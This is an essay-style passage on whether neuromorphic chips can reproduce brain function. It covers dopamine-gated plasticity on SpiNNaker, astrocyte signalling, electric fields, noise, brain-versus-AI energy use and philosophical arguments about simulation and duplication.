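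A chip's response to these tests should be compared with the range of responses in healthy animals, since no single response is correct. Half of the 14 crab pacemakers stopped by 31 °C, so a chip that stops at 29 °C is within the normal range, but one that stops at 15 °C isn't, because real pyloric rhythms are stable there. Cold may be a sharper test than heat, because a chip that failed in a different order from the animals would be easy to spot. In *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness*, most rhythms that failed in the cold first slowed down, then usually lost the LP neuron, and finally lost the pacemaker.

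This standard works only for a chip that represents a typical member of a species. A chip meant to predict how one patient will respond to a drug has to match that patient, and two people with the same recorded activity may need different chips. Its makers would have to perturb the patient's own brain within safe limits, but the tests that best reveal hidden differences are often those that push a circuit until it fails.

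## Which chemical and physical processes lie outside the wiring diagram, and can a chip do without them?

Many drugs change how a brain works without adding or removing connections. Caffeine, for example, blocks the receptors for adenosine, a chemical that spreads through the fluid between cells. A wiring diagram shows neither the adenosine nor the receptors. It also leaves out the non-neuronal cells called glia, the electric fields around neurons, the random behaviour of individual molecules, and the reactions that make a synapse stronger or weaker.

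A chip may be able to imitate these processes without containing them. Suppose a chain of fifty chemical reactions affects the brain's spikes only by changing how much transmitter one group of synapses releases. A chip that stores this amount as a number and changes it at the right times will produce the same spikes. This shortcut works only if the chain acts through a few quantities. If a thousand synapses on one cell each respond to their own local chemistry, the chip needs at least a thousand numbers, and its designers need to know the rules for changing them.

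Experiments can test whether a process produces its effect through one quantity alone. If it does, changing that quantity directly should reproduce the effect, and holding it constant should abolish the effect.

| Process | Typical duration | Typical reach | What a chip would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators | under a second to minutes | micrometres to whole brain regions | local concentrations, and each cell type's response to them |
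| Neuropeptides | seconds to minutes or longer | often well beyond the synapse | lists of the cells that release and detect each one |
| Glial signals | seconds to minutes | thousands of synapses | a slow variable for each glial cell |
| Electric fields | as long as the currents flow | micrometres to millimetres | an extra input calculated from nearby currents |
| Molecular noise | under a millisecond to tens of milliseconds | one channel or synapse | random numbers or noisy circuits |
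| Chemistry of plasticity | milliseconds to years | usually one synapse | several changing numbers for each synapse |

### How dopamine can reward an action that is already over

Most neuromodulators act through receptors that start reactions inside the cell, so their effects build up and fade more slowly than those of ordinary synapses. Dopamine also reaches a great many synapses at once. For an animal to learn that pressing a lever brings a drink two seconds later, the dopamine somehow has to strengthen the synapses that caused the press and leave the others alone. But by the time the drink arrives, the spikes that caused the press are over and many other neurons have fired.

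Izhikevich (2007), in *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling*, proposed that each synapse keeps a temporary chemical trace of its recent activity. Izhikevich and Edelman (2008), in *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, used the same idea in a simulation of a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. As *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* sets them out, the equations for the dopamine-gated synapse are, in slightly simplified form:

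dc/dt = −c/τc + a jump when the two cells fire close together

dd/dt = −d/τd + dopamine release

ds/dt = c × d

Here c is the trace, d is the dopamine concentration and s is the synapse's strength. The trace jumps up if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and down if the sending cell fires just after. It therefore records whether the synapse might have helped cause a spike. The strength changes only while the trace and dopamine are both present.

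The timeline below uses a time constant of 0.2 seconds for dopamine, as in Izhikevich's patent on the model, and 1 second for the trace, as in *PyGeNN*, which describes software that runs the same rule on graphics processors. The units are arbitrary.

| Time | Event | Trace c | Dopamine d | Change in s so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | One cell fires, then the next, and the animal presses the lever | 1 | 0 | 0 |
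| 1 s | The animal waits | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 s | The drink arrives and triggers dopamine release | 0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.2 s | Dopamine is fading | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.0158 |
| 3 s | Dopamine has almost gone | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0225 |

Dopamine that arrives two seconds after a synapse was active has 14% of the effect of dopamine that arrives at once, so the animal may need many trials to learn. Another synapse, last active five seconds before the animal drinks, changes only a twentieth as much as the one active two seconds before.

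The rule suits networks with low firing rates, where spikes fired during the wait rarely disturb the trace. Izhikevich calculates that two neurons firing at random once a second come within 50 milliseconds of each other only about once every 20 seconds. If each fired ten times a second, that would happen about five times a second, and chance pairings would disturb the trace continually.

In a simulation of 1,000 neurons, Izhikevich picked one synapse at random and delivered a reward after the two neurons it connected fired in the right order. That synapse grew steadily towards its maximum strength, while the other 79,999 adjustable synapses did not.

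The biological evidence for the trace was indirect. In the hippocampus, drugs that activate one class of dopamine receptor increase the strengthening of synapses, but not if they arrive 15–25 seconds after the stimulation that triggers the strengthening. This puts an upper limit on how long the trace lasts but doesn't establish that it lasts one second. Izhikevich suggested that the trace might represent the activation of an enzyme such as CaMKII, and acknowledged that nobody had direct evidence for or against the model.

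### Running the rule on a chip

*Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* (Mikaitis, Pineda García and colleagues, 2018) implements this synapse on the first-generation SpiNNaker machine. Simulated dopamine neurons send special spike messages that raise a stored dopamine level in the receiving neuron without changing its membrane potential.

SpiNNaker keeps its synapses in separate memory chips, and reading all of them at every time step would take too long. A core therefore leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives there, then works out everything that has happened since the last one. It can do this because the trace and the dopamine both fade exponentially. If they start at c₀ and d₀ and nothing else happens for a time t, the strength changes by

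Δs = c₀ d₀ τ (1 − e^(−t/τ)), where 1/τ = 1/τc + 1/τd.

With the time constants above, τ is a sixth of a second. One calculation replaces hundreds of small steps, so imitating slow, smoothly changing chemistry takes fairly little computation. The rule took about twice as much processing time as SpiNNaker's ordinary plasticity rules, but Mikaitis and colleagues could still run a network of up to 10,000 neurons in real time while it learned to associate a stimulus with a reward.

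They also tested a single synapse by delivering dopamine between 4 milliseconds and 3 seconds after the cells fired. The effect shrank as the delay grew and disappeared at around 2.4 seconds. Exponential decay never reaches zero, so this cut-off probably comes from the chip's integer arithmetic, which rounds very small values to zero.

Engineers call rules like this three-factor rules because they combine the spikes of two cells with a third signal, such as reward. Intel's Loihi 2 supports them too. On BrainScaleS-2, circuits at each synapse record how closely the two cells' spikes coincide, and small processors on the chip can combine these records with a reward signal.

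### When one dopamine level is not enough

A single number for dopamine doesn't capture how differently cells respond to it. *Glial-Dopamine crosstalk* describes five types of dopamine receptor, in two classes with opposite effects on a messenger molecule inside the cell. The receptors also differ in how much dopamine it takes to activate them and how quickly they act. A chip can represent these differences by storing a different response for each cell type.

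A chip may also need several learning rules. *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* extends Izhikevich's trace to synapses between the cortex and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, and makes the effect of a spike pair depend on dopamine in a more complicated way than multiplication. *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles* compares three rules and finds that none is best for every job. These differences favour chips with programmable synapses over circuits built for one equation.

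Dopamine levels also vary from place to place. In the striatum, cells take dopamine back up with a time constant of about 0.1 seconds, and a small molecule diffuses only about 10 micrometres through brain tissue in that time. Izhikevich's model uses the same concentration for every synapse, but a more realistic model would track local concentrations. A mouse brain has a volume of about half a cubic centimetre, so storing one concentration for each cube of tissue 20 micrometres wide would take about 60 million numbers, less than a thousandth of the number of synapses.

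Neuropeptides, which the fly model leaves out, are a bigger problem because much of the necessary data is missing. Many of them diffuse beyond the synapse and act on any cell with the right receptor. A chip could easily store a table of which neurons release and detect each one. For 50 neuropeptides and a fly's 140,000 neurons, the table would have 14 million entries, most of them zero, which is about as many as the model's 15 million connections. But designers would also have to know how much of each neuropeptide a cell releases, how far it spreads and what it does to the cells that detect it.

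### Norepinephrine acts through astrocytes

Astrocytes are star-shaped glial cells with fine branches that surround synapses. They don't fire spikes, but the calcium inside them rises when they detect certain chemicals, including norepinephrine (noradrenaline). Neuroscientists long assumed that norepinephrine changes synapses by acting directly on neurons.

Lefton, Wu and colleagues tested this on slices of mouse hippocampus (*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, 2024; published in *Science* in May 2025). Norepinephrine weakened the excitatory synapses. The team then removed possible steps in the process one at a time.

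| What the team did | Effect of norepinephrine on the synapses |
|---|---|
| Deleted its receptor from neurons | unchanged |
| Deleted its receptor from astrocytes | none |
| Blocked about 75% of the astrocytes' calcium response | about a fifth of normal |
| Added an enzyme that destroys adenosine | none |
| Used mice without an enzyme that makes adenosine | none, although adding adenosine still weakened the synapses |

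Norepinephrine raises calcium in the astrocytes, which makes them release ATP, a molecule better known for carrying energy inside cells. Enzymes outside the cells turn the ATP into adenosine, which makes the sending side of the synapse less likely to release its transmitter.

In the cells that the team's virus reached, the deletions removed only 46% of the intact copies of the receptor gene from neurons and 37% from astrocytes. But only the astrocyte deletion abolished the effect, even though it was less complete, so surviving receptors on neurons are unlikely to explain the results.

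Adenosine passes both parts of the test for the shortcut, since adding it mimics norepinephrine and removing it abolishes norepinephrine's effect. A chip could therefore represent this pathway with one slow variable. When the team used light to make the norepinephrine fibres fire, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off. A variable with a time constant of 40 seconds would fade at about the right speed, with 5% left after two minutes.

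The variable has to reduce the synapse's probability of release, and the chip has to let that probability rise briefly after each spike. When two signals arrived 200 milliseconds apart, norepinephrine weakened the response to the first proportionally more than the response to the second. A chip that only reduced the synapse's strength would weaken both by the same proportion.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, found a similar pathway in living zebrafish larvae. They held each fish still in front of moving stripes and tracked its tail. When the stripes stopped responding to its swimming, as if the fish were getting nowhere, it struggled harder and then gave up for tens of seconds. Norepinephrine neurons drove both stages. Caffeine and a drug that stops norepinephrine from activating the fish's astrocyte-like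 cells each reduced the giving up without affecting the struggling. Releasing extra ATP made fish give up sooner.

A chip could reproduce this with a fast excitatory effect and a slow inhibitory one. But its designers couldn't just copy the mouse synapse, because adenosine in the fish acts through a different receptor and excites neurons that suppress swimming.

The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* reports that astrocytes in fruit fly larvae did not respond to dopamine until they had been exposed to the fly's equivalent of norepinephrine. They then put more dopamine receptors on their surface. A chip would therefore have to store how sensitive each astrocyte is as well as how active it is. In these larvae, higher calcium in the astrocytes increased the activity of neurons, but *Astrocyte Ca2+ Influx Negatively Regulates Neuronal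 Activity* describes an earlier fly experiment in which raising it suppressed neurons and quickly paralysed the animals. Calcium alone is not enough to predict how an astrocyte will affect neurons.

It is also unclear how finely astrocytes control their synapses. Lefton and colleagues estimate that one astrocyte's branches surround about 100,000 synapses. If each astrocyte acts as a unit, modeling a mouse brain's 100 billion to 1 trillion synapses would need only 1 to 10 million extra variables, one per astrocyte. But calcium can also rise in one small part of an astrocyte. Chen and colleagues reduced the large, whole-cell calcium rises in their fish while leaving many of the small ones intact, and the fish spent less time passive. The large rises therefore seem to matter most for giving up, but the small ones might matter for something else.

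### Activity that crosses a cut

When current flows into one part of a neuron and out of another, it creates a small electric field in the surrounding fluid. This field slightly shifts the membrane potentials of nearby cells, an effect called ephaptic coupling. One neuron's field is tiny, but when many parallel neurons are active together, their fields add up.

In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex* (2021), Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues separated the effects of electric fields from those of synapses by cutting slices of visual cortex in two and leaving the halves touching. The slices produced a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep, with a burst of activity about every four seconds. The field from one half reached the other at about 4% of its original strength. It also crossed a thin sheet of Teflon, so chemicals leaking through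 the cut can't explain how it reached the other half.

Next, the team used tiny drops of glutamate to speed up or slow down the rhythm in one half. In 10 of 16 slices, the rhythm in the other half changed in the same direction, over about 17 seconds. The rates matched only loosely; in one slice, the team triggered 0.66 bursts a second in one half and recorded 0.77 in the other. When they turned one half upside down, the field still crossed the cut, but one half no longer followed the other's rhythm in any of five trials on three slices. This suggests that a field influences neighbouring neurons only if they point the same way as the neurons that produce it.

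Dominique Durand's group at Case Western Reserve University found a similar effect in the hippocampus. *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (2019) reports slow waves that travel at about 0.1 metres a second even without working synapses or gap junctions. The waves crossed a complete cut through the tissue, and applied electric fields about as strong as the brain's own could alter or stop them. According to Neuroscience News' *Discovering a New Form of Communication in the Brain*, the journal's reviewers asked for more experiments before accepting this, and the group described "some resistance and incredulity" in Physiology News. In *Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction*, waves too weak to cause spikes crossed cuts in six slices at about the same speed.

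Fields can therefore carry activity between pieces of tissue, but how much they matter in a normal brain is still uncertain. The slices were highly synchronised, which makes their fields unusually strong. In an awake brain, neurons fire less in step, so their fields partly cancel. Strong effects are more likely in epileptic activity. *Region‐specific differences and areal interactions underlying transitions in epileptiform activity* describes five slices in which the hippocampus kept setting the pace for the neighbouring cortex, at 0.47 discharges a second, after researchers cut away the tissue containing any synaptic route between them. Fields could explain this, but so could potassium building up in the fluid. The question is hard to settle in a living brain because the same currents produce both the spikes and the field, so researchers can't switch off the field alone.

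If slow fields matter, a chip can approximate them with little extra computation. Rebollo and colleagues reproduced their results with a model of two patches of cortex connected only by a field. A chip could add up the currents in each patch and give neighbouring patches a small extra input. It would have to store each neuron's position and orientation and, because point neurons have no dendrites, estimate the currents that would flow along them.

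Simulating the fields between individual axons would take far more computation. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization* simulates 100 axons, each a micrometre wide, and calculates how the voltage outside them varies along their length. The axons' spikes were less synchronised when the axons could not affect each other through this voltage. To reproduce this effect, a chip that stores each axon as an entry in a table would have to simulate the axon's whole length instead. *Fields or firings* suggests that such effects occur where axons without insulating myelin are packed together, as in the retina and the olfactory nerve.

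### Does a chip need randomness?

Ion channels open and close at random. If each of 100 channels has a 10% chance of being open, 10 will be open on average, but the number typically varies by 3, or 30%. With 10,000 channels, the variation is only 3%. Random channel openings therefore matter most in small structures such as thin axons. Synapses are random too. Many often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives, and they occasionally release some without one.

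A chip that uses only the average strength of each synapse can get the firing wrong. Suppose a cell needs 7 millivolts to fire and receives spikes from ten synapses at once. If each synapse always contributes 0.5 millivolts, the total is 5 and the cell never fires. If each synapse releases transmitter half the time and contributes 1 millivolt when it does, the average total is still 5, but seven or more synapses release in 17% of trials, and the cell fires. If norepinephrine then lowers the chance of release from 50% to 40%, the cell fires in only 5% of trials. A chip with averaged synapses would show no change, because its cell doesn't fire in either case.

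Randomness can also help a network get started. When Izhikevich and Edelman triggered activity in their simulated brain with a few spikes, it died out within seconds. They then made each synapse release transmitter at random about once a second, and let the synapses strengthen and weaken for 30 simulated minutes. When they turned the random releases off, the network kept itself active, so it had needed the noise only while its synapses were adjusting. However, this is evidence about one model, and networks of fewer than about 10,000 neurons couldn't sustain themselves this way.

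A chip needs random events of the right size and frequency, but copying the brain's particular events would be pointless. In the noise-free version of the simulation, adding a single spike changed the activity of the whole network, and the overall signal became clearly different after an average of 400 milliseconds. Digital chips can generate random numbers, and some analog devices are naturally noisy. Manufacturing differences between transistors can't supply this randomness, because they stay the same from one trial to the next.

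### The chemistry inside a synapse

Lasting changes in a synapse often begin when calcium enters through NMDA receptors. The calcium activates enzymes that lead the cell to add receptors to the synapse or remove them. Over hours, the cell can make new proteins and the synapse can grow. Most of this happens in a space about a micrometre wide, so two neighbouring synapses can be in quite different chemical states.

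Izhikevich and Edelman reduced all this to a few numbers per synapse: the trace, the lasting strength, and a factor that jumps up or down with every incoming spike and recovers over hundreds of milliseconds. A point neuron can't follow their rule for lasting change, because the rule also depends on spikes in the local branch of the dendrite. Under this rule, a synapse can strengthen even if the cell body stays silent.

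Even this simplified chemistry accounts for most of the model's equations. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* counts four equations for each synapse, or about two billion in total, compared with two for each neuron or section of dendrite. Plasticity also rules out some ways of saving memory, such as the shared entries that let the fly connectome fit on 12 chips.

Nobody knows how many variables a model of a synapse needs. A learning rule with one trace may be enough to learn which lever brings a drink, but it might fail to predict which memories survive for a year, because that could depend on proteins the rule leaves out.

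### Where the shortcut works

The number of values a chip has to store is a better guide to how hard a process is to reproduce than the complexity of its chemistry. In a mouse-sized system, local dopamine levels would take about 60 million values, and whole-cell astrocyte signals up to about 10 million. One trace per synapse would take 100 billion to 1 trillion. All three change slowly, but only the traces require as much memory as the connections.

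On present evidence, the shortcut works best for neuromodulators that spread widely. *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use* (2026) reports that destroying one small group of norepinephrine neurons in zebrafish almost abolished the effect of low oxygen on fast activity in neurons and astrocyte-like cells across the brain, so a few signals can have widespread effects. The shortcut also looks suitable for the norepinephrine pathway through astrocytes, slow electric fields and random transmitter release, and it may suit neuropeptides once biologists have mapped them. It takes more resources for plasticity and for fields between individual axons, and it could fail for astrocytes if their small local signals matter.

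Yoo, El-Srouji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering the Brain*, hypothesise that silicon can't faithfully reproduce behaviour driven by ions, molecules and structural changes, and propose building with new materials. SpiNNaker is a counterexample to the broadest version of this claim, since it runs a dopamine-gated synapse on ordinary silicon. This doesn't show that the synapse's equations are complete, however, and new materials could still make plasticity more efficient. Yoo and colleagues describe ion-based artificial synapses whose conductance changes either briefly or for a long time, depending on the design. A conductance change that fades by itself could act as the trace, so the chip wouldn't have to store and update a separate number.

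How much chemistry a chip can leave out also depends on which drugs its users want to study. A chip with one adenosine variable per astrocyte could imitate caffeine by reducing that variable's effect on synapses. Silodosin, which blocks the astrocytes' norepinephrine receptor, is harder to imitate. Lefton and colleagues found that it strengthened synapses even without added norepinephrine, apparently because the astrocytes were already slightly active. If the chip's adenosine variable rests at zero, blocking the receptor will do nothing until norepinephrine arrives.

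## Does brain-like function depend on what the machine is made of?

An adenosine variable matters for studying caffeine on a chip, but machines can do some of the hardest things that brains do without any counterpart to brain chemistry. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that helps to describe how often prime numbers occur. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. OpenAI had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results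 at once in October.

Models like Claude run on ordinary digital processors. Their "neurons" are numbers that the processor calculates by multiplying other numbers by weights, adding the results and applying a simple function to the total. This calculation doesn't simulate a biological neuron's spikes, charge leakage or transmitter release.

A proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it, so these results pass the task test even if people disagree about what the machine understands. A person also worked on the Riemann proof, but it is hard to argue that the machine's share required neural physics. Williams says this kind of ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Even if that were true, much of what we call thinking would still be possible without anything like a neuron's membrane.

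The other three tests are different because a language model has no spikes to compare with a mathematician's and no potassium channels for a drug to block.

People also learn from far fewer words than large language models do. Someone who hears or reads 200 words a minute for ten hours a day takes in about 1.1 billion words in 25 years, while developers typically train these models on trillions. The comparison is rough, because people also learn by looking and touching, and they start with a brain that evolution has shaped. It also doesn't show whether the hardware is responsible, since a better learning method might close the gap on the same chips.

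### Comparing energy use fairly

People often compare a 20-watt brain with a data centre that draws megawatts. In Princeton Engineering's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing*, the engineer Tian-Ming Fu puts the brain's consumption at about a millionth of what AI systems use for similar tasks. The article doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Power comparisons can also mislead, because one machine may be handling requests from thousands of people at once.

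*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy the brain and language models use per word. People speak about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules in that time, or about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia graphics processors used significantly less per word.

Difficult questions take more energy because the answers are longer. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that, at settings that minimise energy use, a problem-solving response on Nvidia's B200 processors takes an average of 4,625 joules, 25 times as much as a conversational reply. A brain uses that much in just under four minutes, so the machine uses less energy than the brain of a person who needs longer than that to solve the same problem.

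These comparisons count the energy for everything the brain does while it talks or thinks, including seeing and keeping the body alive. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports that effortful tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or about one watt. If we count only that extra watt, speaking takes 0.3 joules per word instead of 6. Both choices are defensible, but Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole 20 watts because a brain can't switch off its other work.

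Brains and AI processors can also be compared by counting synaptic events and operations per joule. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that the average neuron fires 0.7 times a second and that the brain has 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion synapses, which comes to 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Most of the 170 AI processors in a survey performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, but some that use low-precision numbers approached or exceeded that figure. A multiplication is a crude stand-in for a synapse, though, because synapses release transmitter at random and change with use.

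The low energy per word also depends on batching, in which a processor handles many people's requests together. The processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory, but one fetch can serve the whole batch. If each fetch takes k joules and each word takes another m joules, a batch of b requests uses about m + k/b joules per word. With k at 20 and m at 0.2, a single user's request uses 20.2 joules per word, while a batch of 100 uses only 0.4 joules per word. A brain is efficient without batching because its synapses store their strengths where the brain uses them.

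Neuromorphic chips may save the most energy in standalone devices such as cameras and drones. In *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, Riaz expects the chips to work alongside graphics processors rather than replace them.

The brain has a clearer advantage in learning. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, or 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy, and training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours. But developers can copy a trained model for millions of users, whereas every person has to learn separately.

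### Copying only what suits the hardware

If ordinary chips can do so much, engineers need a reason to copy any particular feature of the brain. Laydevant, Wright and colleagues argue in *The hardware is the software* (2023) that engineers should choose features that suit the physics of their devices.

They illustrate this with an imaginary species whose ancestors evolved to produce and detect laser light. In human cortex, communication takes about 35 times as much energy as computation. Light can carry signals over long distances with little energy, so this species' brains wouldn't face the same constraint and would probably have a very different layout. They would still need to predict their surroundings in order to move through them. An engineer learning from human brains would therefore do better to copy their ability to predict than their layout.

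Carver Mead's silicon retina worked well partly because transistors naturally respond to light logarithmically, as a retina does. Laydevant and colleagues think that later designers often translated biology poorly, by reducing it to an idealised equation and then making their circuits implement that equation. This can require complicated electronics and waste useful properties the device already has.

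The history of AI supports part of this argument. Graphics processors are very good at multiplying large grids of numbers, and the neural networks that succeeded rely heavily on this operation. Those networks use many connected units, an idea from neuroscience, but mostly leave out spikes and ion channels.

Address-event communication fits this advice because it exploits the speed of metal wires, though engineers adopted it decades earlier.

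However, the argument is about building useful machines. Selective copying makes it easier for a machine to pass the task test, but it may leave out parts that an intervention test requires, such as a potassium channel.

### Simulating a fire and duplicating one

Even a machine that includes the potassium channel may represent it only as a number. In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, the philosopher Johannes Brinz uses a forest fire to explain the difference this makes.

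A simple model of the fire is a grid in which each square holds a number representing bare ground, a tree or a burning tree. At every step, a tree next to a burning one catches fire, and a burning tree becomes bare ground. The model also needs an interpretation, which specifies both what the numbers stand for and which physical process makes them change, in this case heat passing from tree to tree. With a different interpretation, a similar grid could describe an infectious disease.

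A simulation only has to have states that correspond to the model's mathematical states. A duplicate must also have the properties that the model describes and change through the same kind of physical process. Brinz compares three systems:

| System | Follows the model's rules | Has parts that burn | Fire spreads by heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that stores each square in two capacitors | yes | no | no |
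| Candles that students light and remove by following the rules | yes | yes | no |
| Matches close enough to set each other alight | yes | yes | yes |

Only the matches duplicate the fire. The candles burn, but the students decide which one to light next.

To apply this to the brain, Brinz starts from Izhikevich and Edelman's model of a million neurons and derives six criteria for a duplicate. The table lists the existing technology Brinz cites for each criterion.

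| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Many parts with the electrical properties of neurons and synapses | SpiNNaker 2 |
| Voltages that spike | Mahowald and Douglas's silicon neuron |
| Activity that depends on moving ions | an ion-based chip from 2017 |
| Synapses that dopamine and enzymes control | Keene's dopamine-sensitive synapse |
| Short-term and long-term plasticity | memristors |
| The right connections between the parts | possibly none |

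No machine meets all six criteria, and Brinz thinks that none comes close.

Some of the matches are only approximate. SpiNNaker 2 stores a membrane potential as a number, so its neurons don't have a biological neuron's capacitance or voltage. The ion criterion is also questionable, because Izhikevich and Edelman designed their equations to reproduce firing without specifying what causes it. Brinz adds ion channels to the list because their equations simplify Hodgkin and Huxley's. Someone who interpreted Izhikevich and Edelman's equations differently would get a different list.

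The definitions help assess claims such as USC Viterbi's that its silver-ion neurons physically embody the behaviour of real ones. The claim is fair if the model of a neuron requires only that moving ions cause a spike, but not if it includes separate sodium and potassium channels.

### Can a chip duplicate a computation?

A computation doesn't need a particular material. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. An electronic gate can represent these values with voltages and a magnetic gate with directions of magnetisation, and both perform the same computation.

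Brinz therefore relaxes the definition for computations. Any physical quantity will do, provided that it rises and falls in proportion to the number it represents and that the parts interact in the arrangement the model describes. In an artificial neural network, each neuron's activity is

output = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where the x's are its inputs, the w's are the weights of its connections and φ is a fixed function. A small teaching model made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys qualifies as a duplicate. The distance a lever moves represents a neuron's activity, and the position of a pulley represents a weight.

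A digital chip doesn't qualify. In a common format, it stores a connection weight of 1 by charging seven of 32 capacitors and a weight of 2 by charging only one, so doubling the weight doesn't double any voltage. The capacitors for two connected neurons also have no closer physical contact than those for two unconnected ones.

An analog chip with memristors is a better candidate because a single property of each memristor, its conductance, can represent a weight. If the artificial neurons connect directly to these memristors, the chip's layout can also match the network. Existing chips can do this only for small networks. Chips that combine analog neurons with a digital address table would probably fail, since a table isn't a set of physical connections.

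One objection to this account is that it lets us call something a duplicate only relative to a model, never outright. Brinz accepts this and points to artificial hearts. A mechanical heart duplicates the way a real heart pumps blood, while a heart printed from living cells duplicates a real heart's tissue but can't pump properly. Engineers therefore need to specify which aspect of the heart they want to duplicate.

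This reply is convincing, but it also limits what the memristor result means. The equation describes an artificial neural network without spikes, dendrites or neuromodulators. A chip that duplicates the network's computation duplicates the brain's only as far as the equation describes the brain, and a machine made of other materials, even wooden levers, could do the same.

Critics might also object that physics allows high-level properties. Temperature is real and measurable even though no single molecule has it, and perhaps a pattern of 32 capacitors has the value 2 in the same way. Brinz replies that whether one thing is hotter than another is objective, whereas a pattern represents 2 only because engineers chose a code. With another code, the same pattern could represent a smaller number.

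I don't find this

 reply as convincing, because the code isn't arbitrary once the chip exists. Its arithmetic circuits treat the pattern for 2 as twice the pattern for 1, and a digital-to-analog converter would turn the two patterns into voltages in that ratio. The point about physical contact has a similar answer. If an experimenter raises the stored activity of one neuron, the neurons it connects to will change and the others won't. A digital chip can therefore pass the intervention test at the level of cells. Whether it also has the same causal process depends on how much the route through the processor matters, and no comparison of spikes will settle that.

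### Could another material do the job in practice?

Philosophers call a process medium independent if it can run in any material with the right structure. Morse code is an example, since flashes, sounds and marks on paper can all carry it. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that neural computation is also medium independent, partly because artificial networks have successfully modeled the visual system.

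In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta argues that a function can depend on its material in practice even if its formal description doesn't specify one. For example, nobody could build a mechanical computer big and fast enough to run a modern word processor, even though the program doesn't specify a material. Her test for the brain is whether there is a formal description that accounts for all its known abilities and that people could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material. She doubts that such a description exists.

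Her argument begins with an arm used for signalling. If the arm has only two permitted positions, it conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys four bits, since 2⁴ = 16. The 16-angle code conveys more information with the same arm, but it won't transfer to a lamp that can only be on or off. In general, a signalling system becomes more efficient by exploiting the peculiarities of its material, which makes it dependent on them.

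Brains need a lot of energy, so evolution should have favoured shortcuts that exploit the physical properties cells already have. Much of the brain's signalling consists of local chemical reactions that need little energy, and cells adapted many of these from reactions they already used for other purposes. Digital computers, by contrast, don't use most of their physical properties, and they need energy to run fans that stop one of them, temperature, from interfering. Chirimuuta concludes that the brain's abilities probably depend heavily on living cells, and that human-like general intelligence on digital hardware isn't feasible.

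Chirimuuta uses "human-like intelligence" to mean the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, achieved by approximating the brain's own processes. She allows that AI may have an alien kind of intelligence, so the Riemann proof doesn't refute her claim.

The argument's weaker step is the inference that because the brain exploits its chemistry, a chip would need too many resources to represent it. The dopamine trace and the adenosine signal both depend on chemistry in the brain, but a chip can imitate each with a slowly changing number. A chip also has advantages that a neuron lacks, such as speed.

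The memory required depends mainly on how many numbers each synapse needs. With 100 trillion synapses and four bytes per number, one number per synapse takes 400 terabytes. That would fill about 1,400 of the largest-memory processors in Olin-Ammentorp's survey, which hold 288 gigabytes each. A thousand numbers per synapse would fill 1.4 million of them. Such a machine would be huge but physically possible, though this estimate leaves out the computation needed to update the numbers. Chirimuuta herself calls for estimates of how much computing a chemically detailed model would need.

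### Building the brain's fields instead of calculating them

Colin Hales also thinks the brain's physics matters, but he believes an inorganic device could reproduce it. *The Model-less Neuromimetic Chip and its Normalization of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* proposes a chip that produces the same kinds of electric and magnetic fields as brain tissue. It would have no program and no equations for neurons. The fields would act on each other directly, and a large enough chip should produce signals like those doctors record from the scalp.

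The best argument for this approach is that designers don't have to decide which effects of the fields to include. A digital chip can include only the effects its designers know about. If brain fields interact in some way that nobody has noticed, a device with the same fields might reproduce that interaction anyway.

Hales was still at an early stage in 2022. In *Neuromorphic Chips*, a mailing-list discussion, he described building a patch of membrane more than 50,000 times life size, with a single artificial ion channel. The article on the chip describes a concept, with prototype results expected in the years ahead.

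The evidence from brain slices gives Hales's idea only modest support. Fields did carry slow rhythms across a cut, but a simple model with one extra input reproduced the effect. His idea requires fields to do something that such a model can't reproduce. He could test this by building two circuits with identical ordinary electrical connections, shielding the parts of one from each other's fields, and checking whether the two circuits still behave alike.

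*Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits* (2025) presents Johnjoe McFadden's related theory that the brain computes partly with its electromagnetic field. McFadden also links the field to consciousness. The two claims need separate evidence, because the field could affect which neurons fire without making the brain conscious.

### Would the machine be conscious?

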